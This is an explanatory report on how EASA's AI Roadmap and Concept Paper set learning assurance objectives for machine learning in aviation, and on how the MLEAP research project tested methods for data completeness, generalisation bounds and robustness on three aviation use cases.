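# How the MLEAP research project fed EASA's AI Roadmap and its machine learning guidance

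## The Roadmap, the Concept Paper and the reason for MLEAP

Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) was a research project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the EU. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. A consortium of three organisations looked for methods a company could use to show EASA that software whose behaviour is learned from data is safe enough for aviation. EASA already had a plan for admitting artificial intelligence (AI) into aviation, called the AI Roadmap, and a Concept Paper on what applicants should demonstrate. For several of the hardest items in that paper, there was no agreed way to do so.

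### How EASA approves conventional software

A company that wants to put a new system on an aircraft has to show that the design meets the applicable safety requirements. Many of these requirements specify an outcome but not a method. For large aeroplanes, for instance, paragraph 25.1309 of EASA's certification specifications requires that failures with worse effects be less likely. A means of compliance (MOC) is a method that EASA accepts for showing that a requirement is met. EASA publishes many of these as "acceptable means of compliance" (AMC), often by referring to an industry standard. An applicant may propose a different method, but then has to persuade EASA that it shows the requirement is met.

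Nobody can test software with every combination of inputs, so aviation relies on development assurance. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) defines this as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Engineers specify what the system should do, turn this into requirements for each piece of software, write code to meet them and test the code against them. Every piece of code should trace back to a requirement. Coverage analysis checks which parts of the code the tests have run, which helps to expose code that no requirement accounts for.

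The amount of this evidence an applicant must provide depends on the assurance level, a grade of rigour based on how serious a failure would be. For items of aircraft equipment, the levels run from A, the most critical, to D.

### Why a trained model does not fit

A machine learning model is a function whose parameters are set by a training algorithm from example data, so no engineer writes the rule that connects a camera image to the answer "runway". In version 1.0 of the Roadmap, EASA (2020) concluded that existing development assurance methods cannot handle the layers of a design that depend on learning. EASA expected those methods to still apply above these layers, where engineers specify what the whole system should do, and below them, in the hardware and core software that run the model.

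With machine learning, requirements can no longer be traced to code. The model's behaviour comes from the data set and the training process, so an auditor can't inspect a line of code to find out why the system acts as it does. Gaps in the data can cause gaps in the behaviour. Coverage analysis also loses most of its value, because almost any input to a neural network runs through the same arithmetic. A test that exercises all of the code therefore reveals little about whether the function is right.

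It is also hard to predict how a trained network will respond to new inputs. A network with fixed parameters is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. But its output for a new input depends on how that input relates to the training data, and a change to the input too small for a person to notice can alter the output. EASA gave the example of a network that told wolves from dogs fairly accurately by detecting snow in the background. Testing it on a set full of wolves in snow would not have revealed the fault.

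In 2020, EASA judged models that keep learning in service to be incompatible with existing certification processes. In 2023, it still expected strong limits on them in safety-related systems.

### Roadmap 1.0 and its four building blocks

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published Roadmap 1.0 in February 2020. The roadmap centres on four "building blocks" for trustworthy AI.

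- Trustworthiness analysis is the gate to the rest, and every application has to go through it. In the 2020 version it measured an application against the EU's seven ethical guidelines, among them human oversight, transparency and technical robustness.
- Learning assurance takes the place of development assurance for the learned part of a system. The scrutiny moves to whether the data sets are correct and complete, whether they carry biases, how well the model performs and what new verification methods might apply.
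- Explainability is the capacity to give people an understandable account of how an application arrives at its output.
- Safety risk mitigation is for cases where nobody can open the "black box" far enough. A monitor might watch the model's output, for example, and hand over to a conventional backup system.

EASA intended to weight the last three blocks according to the type of application, its criticality and the mitigations available. The blocks were mostly headings in 2020, and EASA wrote that all four needed further investigation and research. It planned to map existing research projects, identify the gaps and "promote or launch the missing ones", and MLEAP is one such project.

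### What Roadmap 2.0 changed

EASA published the second version of its AI Roadmap on 10 May 2023, according to AIN's *EASA Updates Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a trade press report. Version 1.0 had concentrated on machine learning, whereas version 2.0 also covers statistical methods, systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge, and hybrids of these. EASA said it widened the scope because aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI.

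With the wider scope, "learning assurance" became "AI assurance". This block now includes learning assurance, the explanations that developers and auditors need, and the recording of data for safety monitoring and accident investigation. Explanations for pilots and controllers moved to a new block, human factors for AI, which replaced the separate block on explainability. MLEAP deals only with learning assurance, so much of EASA's framework is outside its scope.

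The Roadmap also sorts applications by how authority is divided between person and machine. EASA refined the scheme between the two versions, and in 2023 it looked like this:

| Level | Sub-levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance to a human | 1A: human augmentation; 1B: help with decisions and the choice of action | A model ranks the notices that pilots read before a flight (NOTAMs), so that the crew sees the critical ones |
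| 2: human-AI teaming | 2A: cooperation; 2B: collaboration | A virtual co-controller helps an air traffic controller to detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft |
| 3: advanced automation | 3A: a human can override the system; 3B: no human can | A drone acts on its own after losing its control link |

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to D. A Level 1 application can still be highly critical if a pilot relies on its advice at a bad moment. EASA uses both the AI level and the criticality to decide how much an applicant has to show.

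The plan has three phases: exploration and first guidance, consolidation, and "pushing barriers". In version 1.0, guidance was due in 2022 for Level 2 and 2024 for Level 3. Version 2.0 delayed each by a year but kept the dates for final guidance, 2026 for Levels 1 and 2 and 2028 for Level 3. Industry's expected dates slipped much further, from single-pilot airline operations in 2030 in the 2020 timeline to the first approvals of Level 2 systems for these operations around 2035 in the 2023 one. In the November 2025 EASA slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller dates the consolidation phase to 2024–2027.

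EASA foresaw formal rules in the consolidation phase, with new acceptable means of compliance (AMC) incorporating the provisional methods in its Concept Paper. A research finding could eventually carry regulatory weight by this route.

The body of Roadmap 2.0 mentions MLEAP in one sentence, in a passage on research. It says EASA launched the project to help identify anticipated MOC for "challenging objectives of the learning assurance framework". An EASA news item from the same month, *First public deliverable for Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project*, called MLEAP one of the Roadmap's main projects. The Roadmap reports no MLEAP results and assigns the project no milestone of its own. The project's findings were to enter the plan through the Concept Paper.

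### The Concept Paper and its missing methods

EASA turned the building blocks into numbered objectives in the Concept Paper. Issue 01, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, came out in December 2021. It contains objectives and, "where practicable", anticipated MOC, which are methods that EASA provisionally expects to accept.

Without a workable method, an applicant knows what an objective requires them to prove but not how to prove it. Under objective LM-04, for example, an applicant should provide quantifiable guarantees of generalisation, which is how well a model will perform on data not used in training. Theorists have produced many formulas for such guarantees, but it was an open question whether any of them gives a useful number for a real aviation model. EASA acknowledged on its MLEAP project page that several areas of the Concept Paper needed more research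 before efficient and practicable means of compliance (MOC) could exist.

Issue 02, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, followed in March 2024. It extended the guidance to Level 2 applications and grew from 174 pages to 283. Both issues organize learning assurance around the W-shaped process, EASA's adaptation of the conventional development cycle to machine learning. MLEAP took its questions from the harder objectives in that process.

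### The MLEAP contract

The project was in preparation before Issue 01 was final. EASA's notice, which survives in a repost, Inxelo Technologies' *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2021), refers to a call for tender with the number EASA.2020.HVP.18 and a budget of €1,500,000. The European Commission delegated both the contractual and the technical management to EASA. The contract ran from 3 May 2022 to 2 May 2024 and was worth €1,457,400, according to a fact sheet, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. (Slides from the closing event give €1.475 million, which looks like two digits swapped.)

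Airbus Protect, a risk management company in the Airbus group formerly called APSYS, led the consortium. Its partners were the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's national testing and metrology laboratory, and Numalis, a small company in Montpellier that specialises in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a system behaves. Together, the three had expertise in certification, testing and proof. Airbus is a regular applicant to EASA, so a company in an applicant's group led the search for methods that EASA might accept from applicants.

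Three technical tasks made up the research, with two more for communication and management. At the closing event, as the slides from EASA (2024) show, each partner presented one of them:

- Task 1 (LNE) concerned data: how to assess whether the sets used for training, validation and testing are complete and represent the conditions in which the system will operate.
- Task 2 (Airbus Protect) concerned generalisation, including the guarantees that LM-04 calls for.
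- Task 3 (Numalis) concerned robustness and stability, or whether a model keeps working acceptably when its inputs are noisy, unusual or slightly different.

The researchers were to test methods on small public data sets and then on three aviation cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft in photographs, and helping drones avoid collisions. EASA asked for access to the models and development records as well as the reports, so its own staff could follow the work.

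EASA promised that in the short term the project would streamline certification and approval by identifying concrete means of compliance for the learning assurance objectives. It would cover all three AI levels but focus on Levels 1B and 2, where a model starts to influence decisions or to take them under human oversight. In the medium term, it would "alleviate some remaining limitations" on the acceptance of machine learning in safety-critical applications. The first promise can be checked objective by objective, but the second is so vague that almost any progress would satisfy it.

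### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | EASA publishes Roadmap 1.0 |
| April–June 2021 | EASA consults the public on the draft of Concept Paper Issue 01 |
| July 2021 | The notice of the MLEAP tender is online |
| December 2021 | EASA publishes Issue 01 |
| 3 May 2022 | The MLEAP contract begins |
| February 2023 | EASA opens consultation on the draft of Issue 02 |
| 10 May 2023 | EASA publishes Roadmap 2.0 |
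| 11 May 2023 | The consortium publishes its interim report |
| 6 March 2024 | EASA publishes Issue 02 |
| 2 May 2024 | The MLEAP contract ends |
| 28 May 2024 | Date of the final report |
| 3 July 2024 | The consortium presents its results in Cologne |

Issue 02 therefore came out almost twelve weeks before the final report, and the only MLEAP report it could cite was the interim one. EASA described the interim report as containing a review of existing methods, a selection of the promising ones and a description of the aviation cases. The project was to evaluate the chosen methods on those cases in its second year. EASA therefore wrote in Issue 02 that it would complete the anticipated MOC from research results, "in particular" those of MLEAP. The matching note in Issue 01 does not mention the project, which had not yet begun.

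MLEAP and EASA's work on the Concept Paper were more closely connected than the publication dates suggest. EASA reported that preliminary MLEAP results had already contributed to the draft of Issue 02, which went out for consultation three months before the interim report appeared. Guillaume Soudain, who wrote both issues of the Concept Paper, was also EASA's lead for MLEAP's robustness task, and François Triboulet, who reviewed both issues, was its lead for the data task.

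### What each document binds anyone to

None of these documents is law. EASA issued Roadmap 2.0 for information only and described version 1.0 as a starting point for discussion.

The Concept Paper is a little closer to regulation. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives that is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. But an applicant may have to follow its ideas well before they become rules. EASA can bring the paper into a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to handle a specific issue. It can also impose a special condition, an extra requirement for a novel design that the existing specifications do not cover. EASA published the first special condition for machine learning in April 2022, and by May 2023 applicants in general aviation were seeking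 certification of Level 1 systems under it.

The MLEAP Consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), has no such standing. According to its disclaimer, the text expresses the opinion of the organisation that carried out the work, and nobody should rely on it as a commitment "binding in law upon the EASA". A manufacturer that follows one of its recommendations exactly still has to convince EASA that the method is good enough, unless EASA has since adopted that method in its own guidance or rules.

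## The W-shaped process and MLEAP's version of it

MLEAP was meant to serve objectives in a development process that EASA draws as a letter W, which shows the order of the learning assurance work. In Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, EASA defines learning assurance much as it defines development assurance, except that the errors to find and correct are those of a data-driven learning process. The resulting product should also show sufficient generalisation and robustness.

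### From a V to a W

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements to code, and the right arm runs up through the tests, each of which corresponds to a level of requirements on the left.

EASA developed the W with Daedalean, a Zurich company that builds flight control software using machine learning. They ran two joint studies called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). The first, in 2020, examined how far existing guidance for aircraft systems and software applies to neural networks. *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (AVweb, 2021), a press release, describes the W as an essential finding of that study. The second study, which ended in May 2021, covered what the first had left out, including how to put a trained model onto its operational hardware and verify it there.

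EASA used findings from both studies in the draft of Issue 01. Daedalean's chief executive told Aviation Today that the company now had enough "to file a real application for a real system". Like Airbus Protect in MLEAP, Daedalean had an interest in approval and helped to work out how applicants might obtain it.

A neural network needs a second V because engineers develop it in one environment and run it in another. They train it with software that repeatedly adjusts its parameters, then convert it into an inference model, a leaner version with fixed parameters that computes answers on the operational hardware. The conversion can change the model's behaviour, so good test results beforehand do not guarantee that it will behave the same way afterwards. The first V of the W runs down from the requirements to training, then up to verification of the trained model. The second runs down to implementation,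 then up through verification of the inference model and back to the original requirements.

EASA also draws a dotted line across the W, with conventional development assurance applying above it and learning assurance below. The W covers only the "AI/ML constituent", a bounded set of hardware and software that includes at least one trained model and the conventional items that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The rest of the system goes through an ordinary V-shaped process at the same time.

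The table lists each step with the objectives that govern it. DA objectives mainly concern planning and requirements, DM objectives data management, LM objectives learning, and IMP objectives implementation. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions, given as parameters and ranges, for which engineers design the constituent.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Objectives |
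|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, requirements and architecture | System requirements and intended operations | Validated requirements, the ODD and data quality requirements | DA-01 to DA-09 |
| Data management | Data sources, the ODD and data quality requirements | Separate training, validation and test sets | DM-01 to DM-07 |
| Learning process management | Requirements for the constituent | Choice of model and algorithm, acceptance levels, generalisation bounds | LM-01 to LM-04 |
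| Model training | Training and validation sets | A trained model and records of its training | LM-05 to LM-07 |
| Learning process verification | Trained model and test set | A verified model and its final description | LM-08 to LM-15 |
| Model implementation | Model description and platform requirements | An inference model in software or hardware | IMP-01 to IMP-05 |
| Inference model verification and integration | Inference model and test set | A constituent that works on its platform and with its sensors | IMP-06 to IMP-11 |
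| Independent data and learning verification | Evidence from the earlier steps | Confirmation that the verification is complete | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 |
| Requirements verification | Constituent in the complete system | Evidence that it meets each requirement | DA-10 |

### MLEAP's three use cases

The MLEAP Consortium chose three aviation applications that differ in their data and their difficulty, and did not intend to certify any of them.

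- Speech-to-text for air traffic control transcribes radio instructions. The target is a word error rate of 10%, or roughly one mistake for every ten words spoken, regardless of noise, accent and speaking speed. Airbus supplied 150 hours of speech, 100 with French accents and 50 with Chinese ones.
- Automated visual inspection finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The target is 95% accuracy.
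- ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that tells a drone which way to turn when another aircraft comes close. The target is a neural network that fully reproduces the system's existing tables of advice.

The stated inspection target varies. The consortium gives 95% in its summary and its description of the model, but 80% in its technical overview of the three cases. The slides from EASA's closing event give 90% in one place and more than 95% in another. Under objective LM-02, an applicant would have to specify the expected performance as part of the requirements for training.

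### ACAS Xu through the W

ACAS Xu is the easiest case to follow because engineers know its ODD completely. The standard system looks up its advice in tables with about 600 million entries. The consortium puts their size at 2 GB, which is a lot for a drone, so the idea is to replace them with small neural networks.

The process starts with the requirements. The controller has to run once per second and behave like the reference system across the full range of the tables. Its ODD has seven parameters: the distance to the other aircraft (up to 60,760 feet), the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The time parameter can take only nine values and the previous advice only five, which gives 45 combinations, each with its own network. Every network outputs one of the same five pieces of advice: no action,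 a gentle turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a hard turn to either side (3 degrees per second).

Engineers also decide at the system level what happens when a network is wrong. In the ACAS Xu design, the controller switches back to the tables in situations where the network's output differs from theirs. This saves storage only if those situations are rare enough that the drone can carry a small part of the tables.

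In data management, the tables supply both the inputs and the correct answers, so the data needs no labelling, but it still needs preparation. Distances run into the tens of thousands while angles stay between −π and π, and EASA expects developers to rescale data if such differences could disrupt the learning algorithm. Developers then divide the data into a training set for adjusting the model's parameters, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set for verification. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the other two.

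This division suits ACAS Xu poorly. Its developers want the networks to match every entry in the tables, so good performance on unseen data is not really the aim. The consortium acknowledged that the case risks oversimplifying the problem of generalisation and relies on the tables being complete and correct.

Visual inspection has the opposite problem, because nobody can list every photograph an inspector might take. Its ODD includes indoor and outdoor pictures, but the images supplied to the project had no tags to tell them apart, so a developer can't easily check that a data set covers both. The lightning data was also limited, with 440 strikes in only 28 training images.

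Before training, the developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the levels of performance, stability and robustness they will accept. For ACAS Xu, the choice was Lipschitz networks, which limit how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Developers must also confirm that the system cannot keep learning in service.

Inspection again has extra objectives to meet, because its model starts from YOLOv5, an image recognition network that other developers had already trained on everyday objects. Issue 02 has a small family of objectives, RU, for reused models. The applicant has to assess whether the old model suits the new task and prepare to deactivate any functions the new task does not need.

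Developers then alternate between training the model and checking it on the validation set until it performs well enough. Next, they verify it on the test set. The ACAS Xu networks have few inputs, so mathematical tools can check whole regions of the ODD for unsafe advice, while ordinary tests only sample individual points. If a model fails verification, its developers return to the data or the learning settings. EASA warns that they may then need a new test set, because the old one may no longer give an independent check.

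During implementation, engineers freeze the parameters, remove the parts needed only for training and convert the model for its target platform. They may also switch to a simpler number format. In ACAS Xu, the resulting rounding could change a close decision from a gentle turn to no action. If a change like this affects behaviour beyond the agreed tolerances, they have to return to the learning steps and verify the model again.

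Conventional assurance takes over when engineers build the inference model into software or hardware. Under IMP-05, EASA expects its existing guidance to cover most of this work: AMC 20-115D for software, AMC 20-152A for hardware and AMC 20-193 for multicore processors. Graphics processors (GPUs), which are widely used for neural networks, are an important exception. Their internal timing and interference can be hard to predict, and EASA says they will need their own guidance.

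MLEAP did not implement any of its use cases on target hardware. For ACAS Xu, engineers would still have to run the test set on the inference model and explain any differences from the earlier results. They would then test the constituent on its platform, and again with its sensors and neighbouring systems.

The next step is what EASA calls "verification of verification". The applicant checks that the test procedures were correct, that every discrepancy is justified and that the tests covered the ODD, including every pair of its parameters (21 pairs for seven parameters). This work can start before the other steps are complete because developers often go back and forth between them. The final check of the constituent's requirements in the complete system uses conventional methods.

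### Where MLEAP's tasks fit

MLEAP's three tasks cover most of the W below the dotted line. The slides from EASA's closing event assign objectives to each of them:

| Task | Main steps of the W | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Data | Data management; independent verification | DA-03, DA-04, DM-07, DM-08 |
| 2: Generalisation | Learning process management; training; learning process verification | LM-04, LM-07, LM-09, LM-10, LM-14 |
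| 3: Robustness and stability | Learning process verification; inference model verification and integration; independent verification | LM-02, LM-11, LM-12, LM-13 |

MLEAP's large gap is model implementation. The consortium expected the project to have a limited impact on the IMP objectives because it planned no experiments on target hardware. Task 3 extends to the inference model on the diagram, but its experiments could not show how moving a model to aircraft hardware affects it.

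Some of the objective numbers in the final report do not match those in Issue 02. For example, the consortium uses IMP-06 for the performance test of the inference model, but that test is IMP-08 in Issue 02. It also refers to a DM-14, although the DM series in Issue 02 ends at DM-08.

### The six-step pipeline

In Chapter 7 of the final report, the consortium combined its findings into a development pipeline that should work for any application and put the W into practice. It has six steps:

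1. Assess the data. Developers estimate how much they need, check its quality, and clean, balance and split it.
2. Design the model to suit the data and the ODD, and choose the metrics and acceptance criteria.
3. Train the model and evaluate its performance, generalisation and robustness.
4. Return to the data if the model misses its targets.
5. Check performance again after implementation, in the target environment. A serious drop sends developers back to the design.
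6. If the system's requirements change during deployment, go back to the definition of the application and repeat the checks.

Evaluation takes place before and after training. Beforehand, developers assess the quality and volume of the data, calculate generalisation bounds and form a hypothesis about the performance the system needs from the model. They also look for known design mistakes. After training, they measure the model's performance and check the bounds again. The results either confirm the hypothesis, which validates the model, or show where the model needs improvement.

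The early evaluation is useful because discovering a shortage of data before training wastes less work than discovering it afterwards. But it depends on methods that give reliable information about a data set or a model in advance, and finding such methods was the hard part of MLEAP's research.

### How the pipeline differs from EASA's W

EASA already describes learning as highly iterative and sends developers back to the data or the learning settings after a failed verification, so the pipeline's loops back are not new. Issue 02 is more specific about later changes than the consortium's sixth step. It distinguishes between a new installation, a new application, a new development environment and a new hardware platform, and lists the objectives to revisit for each. If only the hardware platform changes, for instance, most of the evidence about data and training remains valid.

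MLEAP adds industrial performance indicators to the process. The consortium argues that standard metrics such as accuracy measure only a model's technical performance and may miss what matters to its users. An inspection model with 95% accuracy could spread its errors evenly across all types of damage, or it could miss most lightning-strike damage. The consortium wants developers to build the users' criteria into training and evaluation. An indicator such as inspection time measures a business benefit and is not evidence of safety. EASA already requires applicants to feed test results into the safety assessment, so the industrial indicators mainly help to show whether a model is useful.

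The other addition is a checklist of common pitfalls, each with its place on the W, its likely effect and a remedy. One of the more concrete entries covers developers who create altered copies of their images before they split the data. Near-identical pictures can then end up in both the training and test sets, so the test is no longer independent. Other entries offer little to act on. For the gap between experimental results and industrial expectations, the consortium recommends reviewing the metrics and training objectives but admits that there is "no typical rule" for doing this.

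The checklist gives at least one misleading remedy. It recommends regularisation for underfitting, where a model is too simple to capture the pattern in its data, and says that this leads to a more complex model. But regularisation normally limits a model's complexity to keep it from fitting its training data too closely. EASA describes it this way in Issue 02, so an applicant should follow EASA on this point.

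The pipeline also covers less than the W-shaped process. It has no separate step for independent verification, which the checklist places under the evaluation of the trained model and implementation. None of the six steps addresses configuration management or quality assurance, which EASA requires throughout development so that an applicant can reproduce and audit the work.

Finally, the consortium designed the pipeline for supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer, and for models that do all their learning before they enter service. Issue 02 also rules out learning in service, so that restriction doesn't limit applicants any further for now. But the pipeline doesn't cover unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels, while Issue 02 includes some initial objectives for it. EASA will at first accept unsupervised learning only at the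 lowest assurance levels, such as level D for aircraft equipment.

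## What MLEAP supplied for each objective

Issue 02 of the Concept Paper mentions MLEAP under five objectives: DM-07 on data, LM-04 and LM-14 on generalisation, and LM-13 and IMP-10 on robustness. For DM-07, EASA had already adopted methods from the project's interim report. For the other four, it wrote only that it expected MLEAP's deliverables to help refine the anticipated means of compliance.

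### Data completeness and representativeness (DM-07)

Under DM-07, an applicant should verify the data throughout data management, including its completeness and representativeness. A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if its samples are independent and follow the distribution the system will meet in operation. These aims can conflict. Lightning damage is rare, so an inspection data set with a realistic share of it may hold too few examples for a model to learn from, but adding more makes the data set less representative.

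One way EASA suggests to check completeness is to divide the range of each operating parameter into intervals, so that every combination of intervals forms a cell, or "hypercube", and count the data points in each cell. With 4 parameters and 10 intervals each, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 cells, and a million samples would put an average of 100 in each. With 10 parameters, there are 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, cells, and at least 99.99% of them would be empty with the same million samples. The method is even harder to apply to photographs, because nobody can list every possible background as a parameter.

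EASA also lists four methods from MLEAP's interim report.

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** reduces data with many features to two or three new axes that keep as much of the variation as possible. The applicant plots the result and looks for clusters and gaps. EASA expects the points of a complete data set to fill the plot evenly.

The MLEAP Consortium tried this on ACAS Xu and expected an even cloud of points, because the system's tables cover the whole ODD by design. Instead, part of the plot consisted of vertical lines with clear gaps between them, even though the data set was complete. To rule out a software error, the researchers ran the same analysis on 13,910 readings from chemical sensors, and it worked normally. They later noticed that each ACAS Xu feature takes only a few values, such as 12 for each aircraft's speed and 41 for each angle, which probably explains the gaps.

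In the ACAS Xu results, a single axis accounted for all of the variation. Distance values in feet are thousands of times larger than angle values in radians, so distance alone could have produced this result. The researchers had not yet checked whether the features needed rescaling, and they called the results inconclusive.

PCA was more informative for the inspection images. The lightning samples formed one tight cluster and one very sparse one. They were either unrepresentative of a narrow range of images or barely covered a wide one, but the plot did not show which. The consortium then added 20 altered copies of each lightning sample and five of each dent. The lightning points now filled the plot much better, which the researchers took as a sign of improved completeness. The pattern for dents changed so much that the added copies may have reduced their representativeness. But the altered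 copies show the same lightning strikes, so a fuller plot is weak evidence that the data cover the strikes an inspector will meet.

**Graph-based analysis** looks for combinations of features with too few samples. It starts with single features, such as "female speaker", and moves on to pairs and larger combinations. Once a combination has fewer samples than a chosen threshold, the search can skip all larger combinations that contain it, because they must fall below the threshold too.

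This method gave the clearest result of the four. In the air traffic control recordings, it identified women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents as underrepresented, so a developer would know which groups to record or test separately. But the method depends on good labels, and many speakers' roles were unknown, while the consortium had to guess what some role codes meant. The inspection images had too few labels for the method, and it added little for ACAS Xu, where every combination is present. EASA also describes a refinement in which software sets the thresholds automatically, but it appears in the final report only as a suggestion for further work.

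**Entropy-based analysis** measures how varied a set of values is. If each value i occurs with probability pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when all values are the same and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when n different values are equally common. EASA suggests that this analysis could reveal complex regions of the data that probably need more samples.

The inspection images had an average entropy of about 7 and a maximum near 8. The consortium concluded that the images were simple because it compared these values with theoretical limits of 19.6 for dent images and 23.9 for lightning images, which it calculated from the number of pixels. This comparison looks wrong, because an image can reach those limits only if every pixel has a different value. A standard 8-bit image has only 256 brightness levels, which limits its entropy to log₂ 256 = 8. If the images were in this format, as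 the results suggest, their entropy was close to that limit.

**Sample-wise similarity analysis** compares two data sets, for instance to check that a test set resembles the training set. The consortium tried it on speech, which had to be converted into lists of numbers. It compared three recordings with exact copies of themselves, which should have given a score of 1. Three runs gave 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66, apparently because the conversion model produced different numbers each time. With another conversion model, the score was 0.96.

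They then compared two sets of three spoken commands with the same meanings but different wording. Average scores ranged from 52% to 86% depending on the conversion model, and one comparison took ten minutes on a laptop. The consortium did not use the method on its aviation cases but still saw some promise in it where developers can compare samples directly. EASA had listed the method in Issue 02 for both completeness and representativeness.

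The researchers also tested methods that are not in Issue 02. Cleanlab, an off-the-shelf tool for finding problems in data sets, flagged 284 of the 3,659 dent training images as blurry and 143 as near-duplicates. It also reported three labelling errors in the inspection data, all false alarms.

The consortium concluded that developers should never rely on a single method and that experts need to analyze the results. No tool it tested measures completeness or representativeness directly. An objective measurement would require information on how often each situation occurs in operation, which developers rarely have.

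EASA had already reached much the same conclusion in Issue 02, citing MLEAP, but was still waiting for additional methods and for criteria on how and when to use them. The final report partly provides these. It includes a selection grid that matches methods to types of data. The consortium also recommends checking the data against the ODD before training, then using the trained model to find further problems. But it calls an absolute test of whether a data set is good enough "an open challenge". As a first step, it suggests that applicants document which methods they chose and why, and that experts judge whether this is sufficient. This procedure is workable, but two experts could disagree about the same data.

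### Generalisation bounds (LM-04 and LM-14)

For the guarantees that LM-04 calls for, EASA defines the generalisation gap G as the difference between a model's error on its training data (E_in) and its expected error in operation (E_out):

G = |E_out − E_in|

A generalisation bound is a statement that this gap will probably stay below some tolerance ε:

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With δ = 0.01, the bound would hold for more than 99% of the training sets developers might have drawn.

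One way to calculate a bound uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of data points that the family can divide into two classes in every possible way. A very flexible family can fit almost anything, including noise, so a low training error is weaker evidence of good performance elsewhere. EASA gives this formula, where d is the VC dimension and N the number of training samples:

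G < √[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from MLEAP, take a VC dimension of 10,000, a million training samples and δ = 0.01. With natural logarithms:

- d · ln(2N/d) = 10,000 × ln 200 ≈ 52,983
- ln(1/δ) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6
- G < √(52,988 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.23

A model with a 2% error rate in training could therefore have an error rate of up to 25% in operation. Large networks usually have a much higher VC dimension, so the bound can easily exceed 1, which makes it uninformative because no error rate can be higher than 1. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data.

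In the meantime, it suggests bounds that use test data and do not depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple one for error rates. With n independent test samples, the difference between the error rate in the test and the one in operation stays below:

√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

As another illustration, for 10,000 test samples and δ = 0.01, the test bound is √(5.298 / 20,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. To get the same figure from the VC formula above, developers would need about 430 million training samples. The VC bound is so much looser because it has to hold for every model that training could have produced, while the test bound applies to one finished model.

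The test bound holds only if the samples are independent and follow the same distribution as the data in operation. Successive frames from one flight, for example, are not independent. Developers also can't keep adjusting the model to improve its score on the same test set. Even when these conditions are met, 1.6 points is a wide margin for a critical function. Making the bound ten times tighter takes a hundred times as much data, or a million test samples.

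MLEAP tested which bounds are useful on real models. The consortium updated a classification of bounds from the first CoDANN study, selected several and calculated them before and after training. It started with small networks that classify pictures of clothing, then moved to the aviation cases. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP* (2024), the executive summary of the final report, that the bounds can be precise for "moderately sized networks" but were inconclusive for deep ones. The inconclusive result affects two of the three use cases, speech and inspection, because both use deep networks.

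The bounds also behaved differently across types of network, so a result for one type does not necessarily apply to another. Some bounds that use the size of a network's parameters were misleading because they tended to get worse as actual generalisation improved. For ACAS Xu, where most situations call for no action, the researchers tried two ways of compensating for the imbalance in the training data, and neither clearly improved generalisation.

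Galibert and colleagues therefore recommend other evidence alongside bounds, including statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, such as "dent or lightning strike" from an inspection system, and sizes the set so that it contains the right answer with a chosen probability. But this probability is an average over many cases, and it holds only if the test data resemble the data in operation.

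Under LM-14, the applicant should use the test set to verify the bounds from LM-04. MLEAP's calculations before and after training offer a pattern for this, but a successful check is useful only if the bound is tight. If a bound allows the error to rise by 23 percentage points, almost any test result will be consistent with it. The lack of useful bounds for deep networks therefore also limits what an applicant can show under LM-14.

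### Robustness (LM-13 and IMP-10)

Under LM-13, an applicant should verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. EASA expects tests with difficult inputs inside the ODD, such as snow or fog for a camera, and with inputs outside it. It also expects "adversarial" tests, which look for inputs that no requirement describes but that make the model misbehave. IMP-10 is the equivalent for the inference model, although EASA does not mention adversarial tests there.

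EASA considered formal methods promising for LM-13 but limited to "local evaluations". MLEAP compared them with statistical and empirical methods, as Galibert and colleagues summarise:

| | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Measure performance on many normal and altered inputs | Prove that a property holds for every input in a region | Let experts judge the system's outputs, or try it in realistic conditions |
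| Strengths | Stability, bias, variance and a broad search for difficult cases | Stability and whether a system can reach an unsafe state | Shows how the working system behaves |
| Main weakness | Samples only a small part of the possible inputs | Hard to apply to large models or large regions | Gives less confidence and depends partly on judgement |

A formal proof might show that a model still outputs "dent" for every image whose pixels differ from a given photograph by no more than 1%. Such a proof is stronger than testing a thousand altered copies because it covers every change within that limit. But the result is local, so it gives no guarantee for other photographs.

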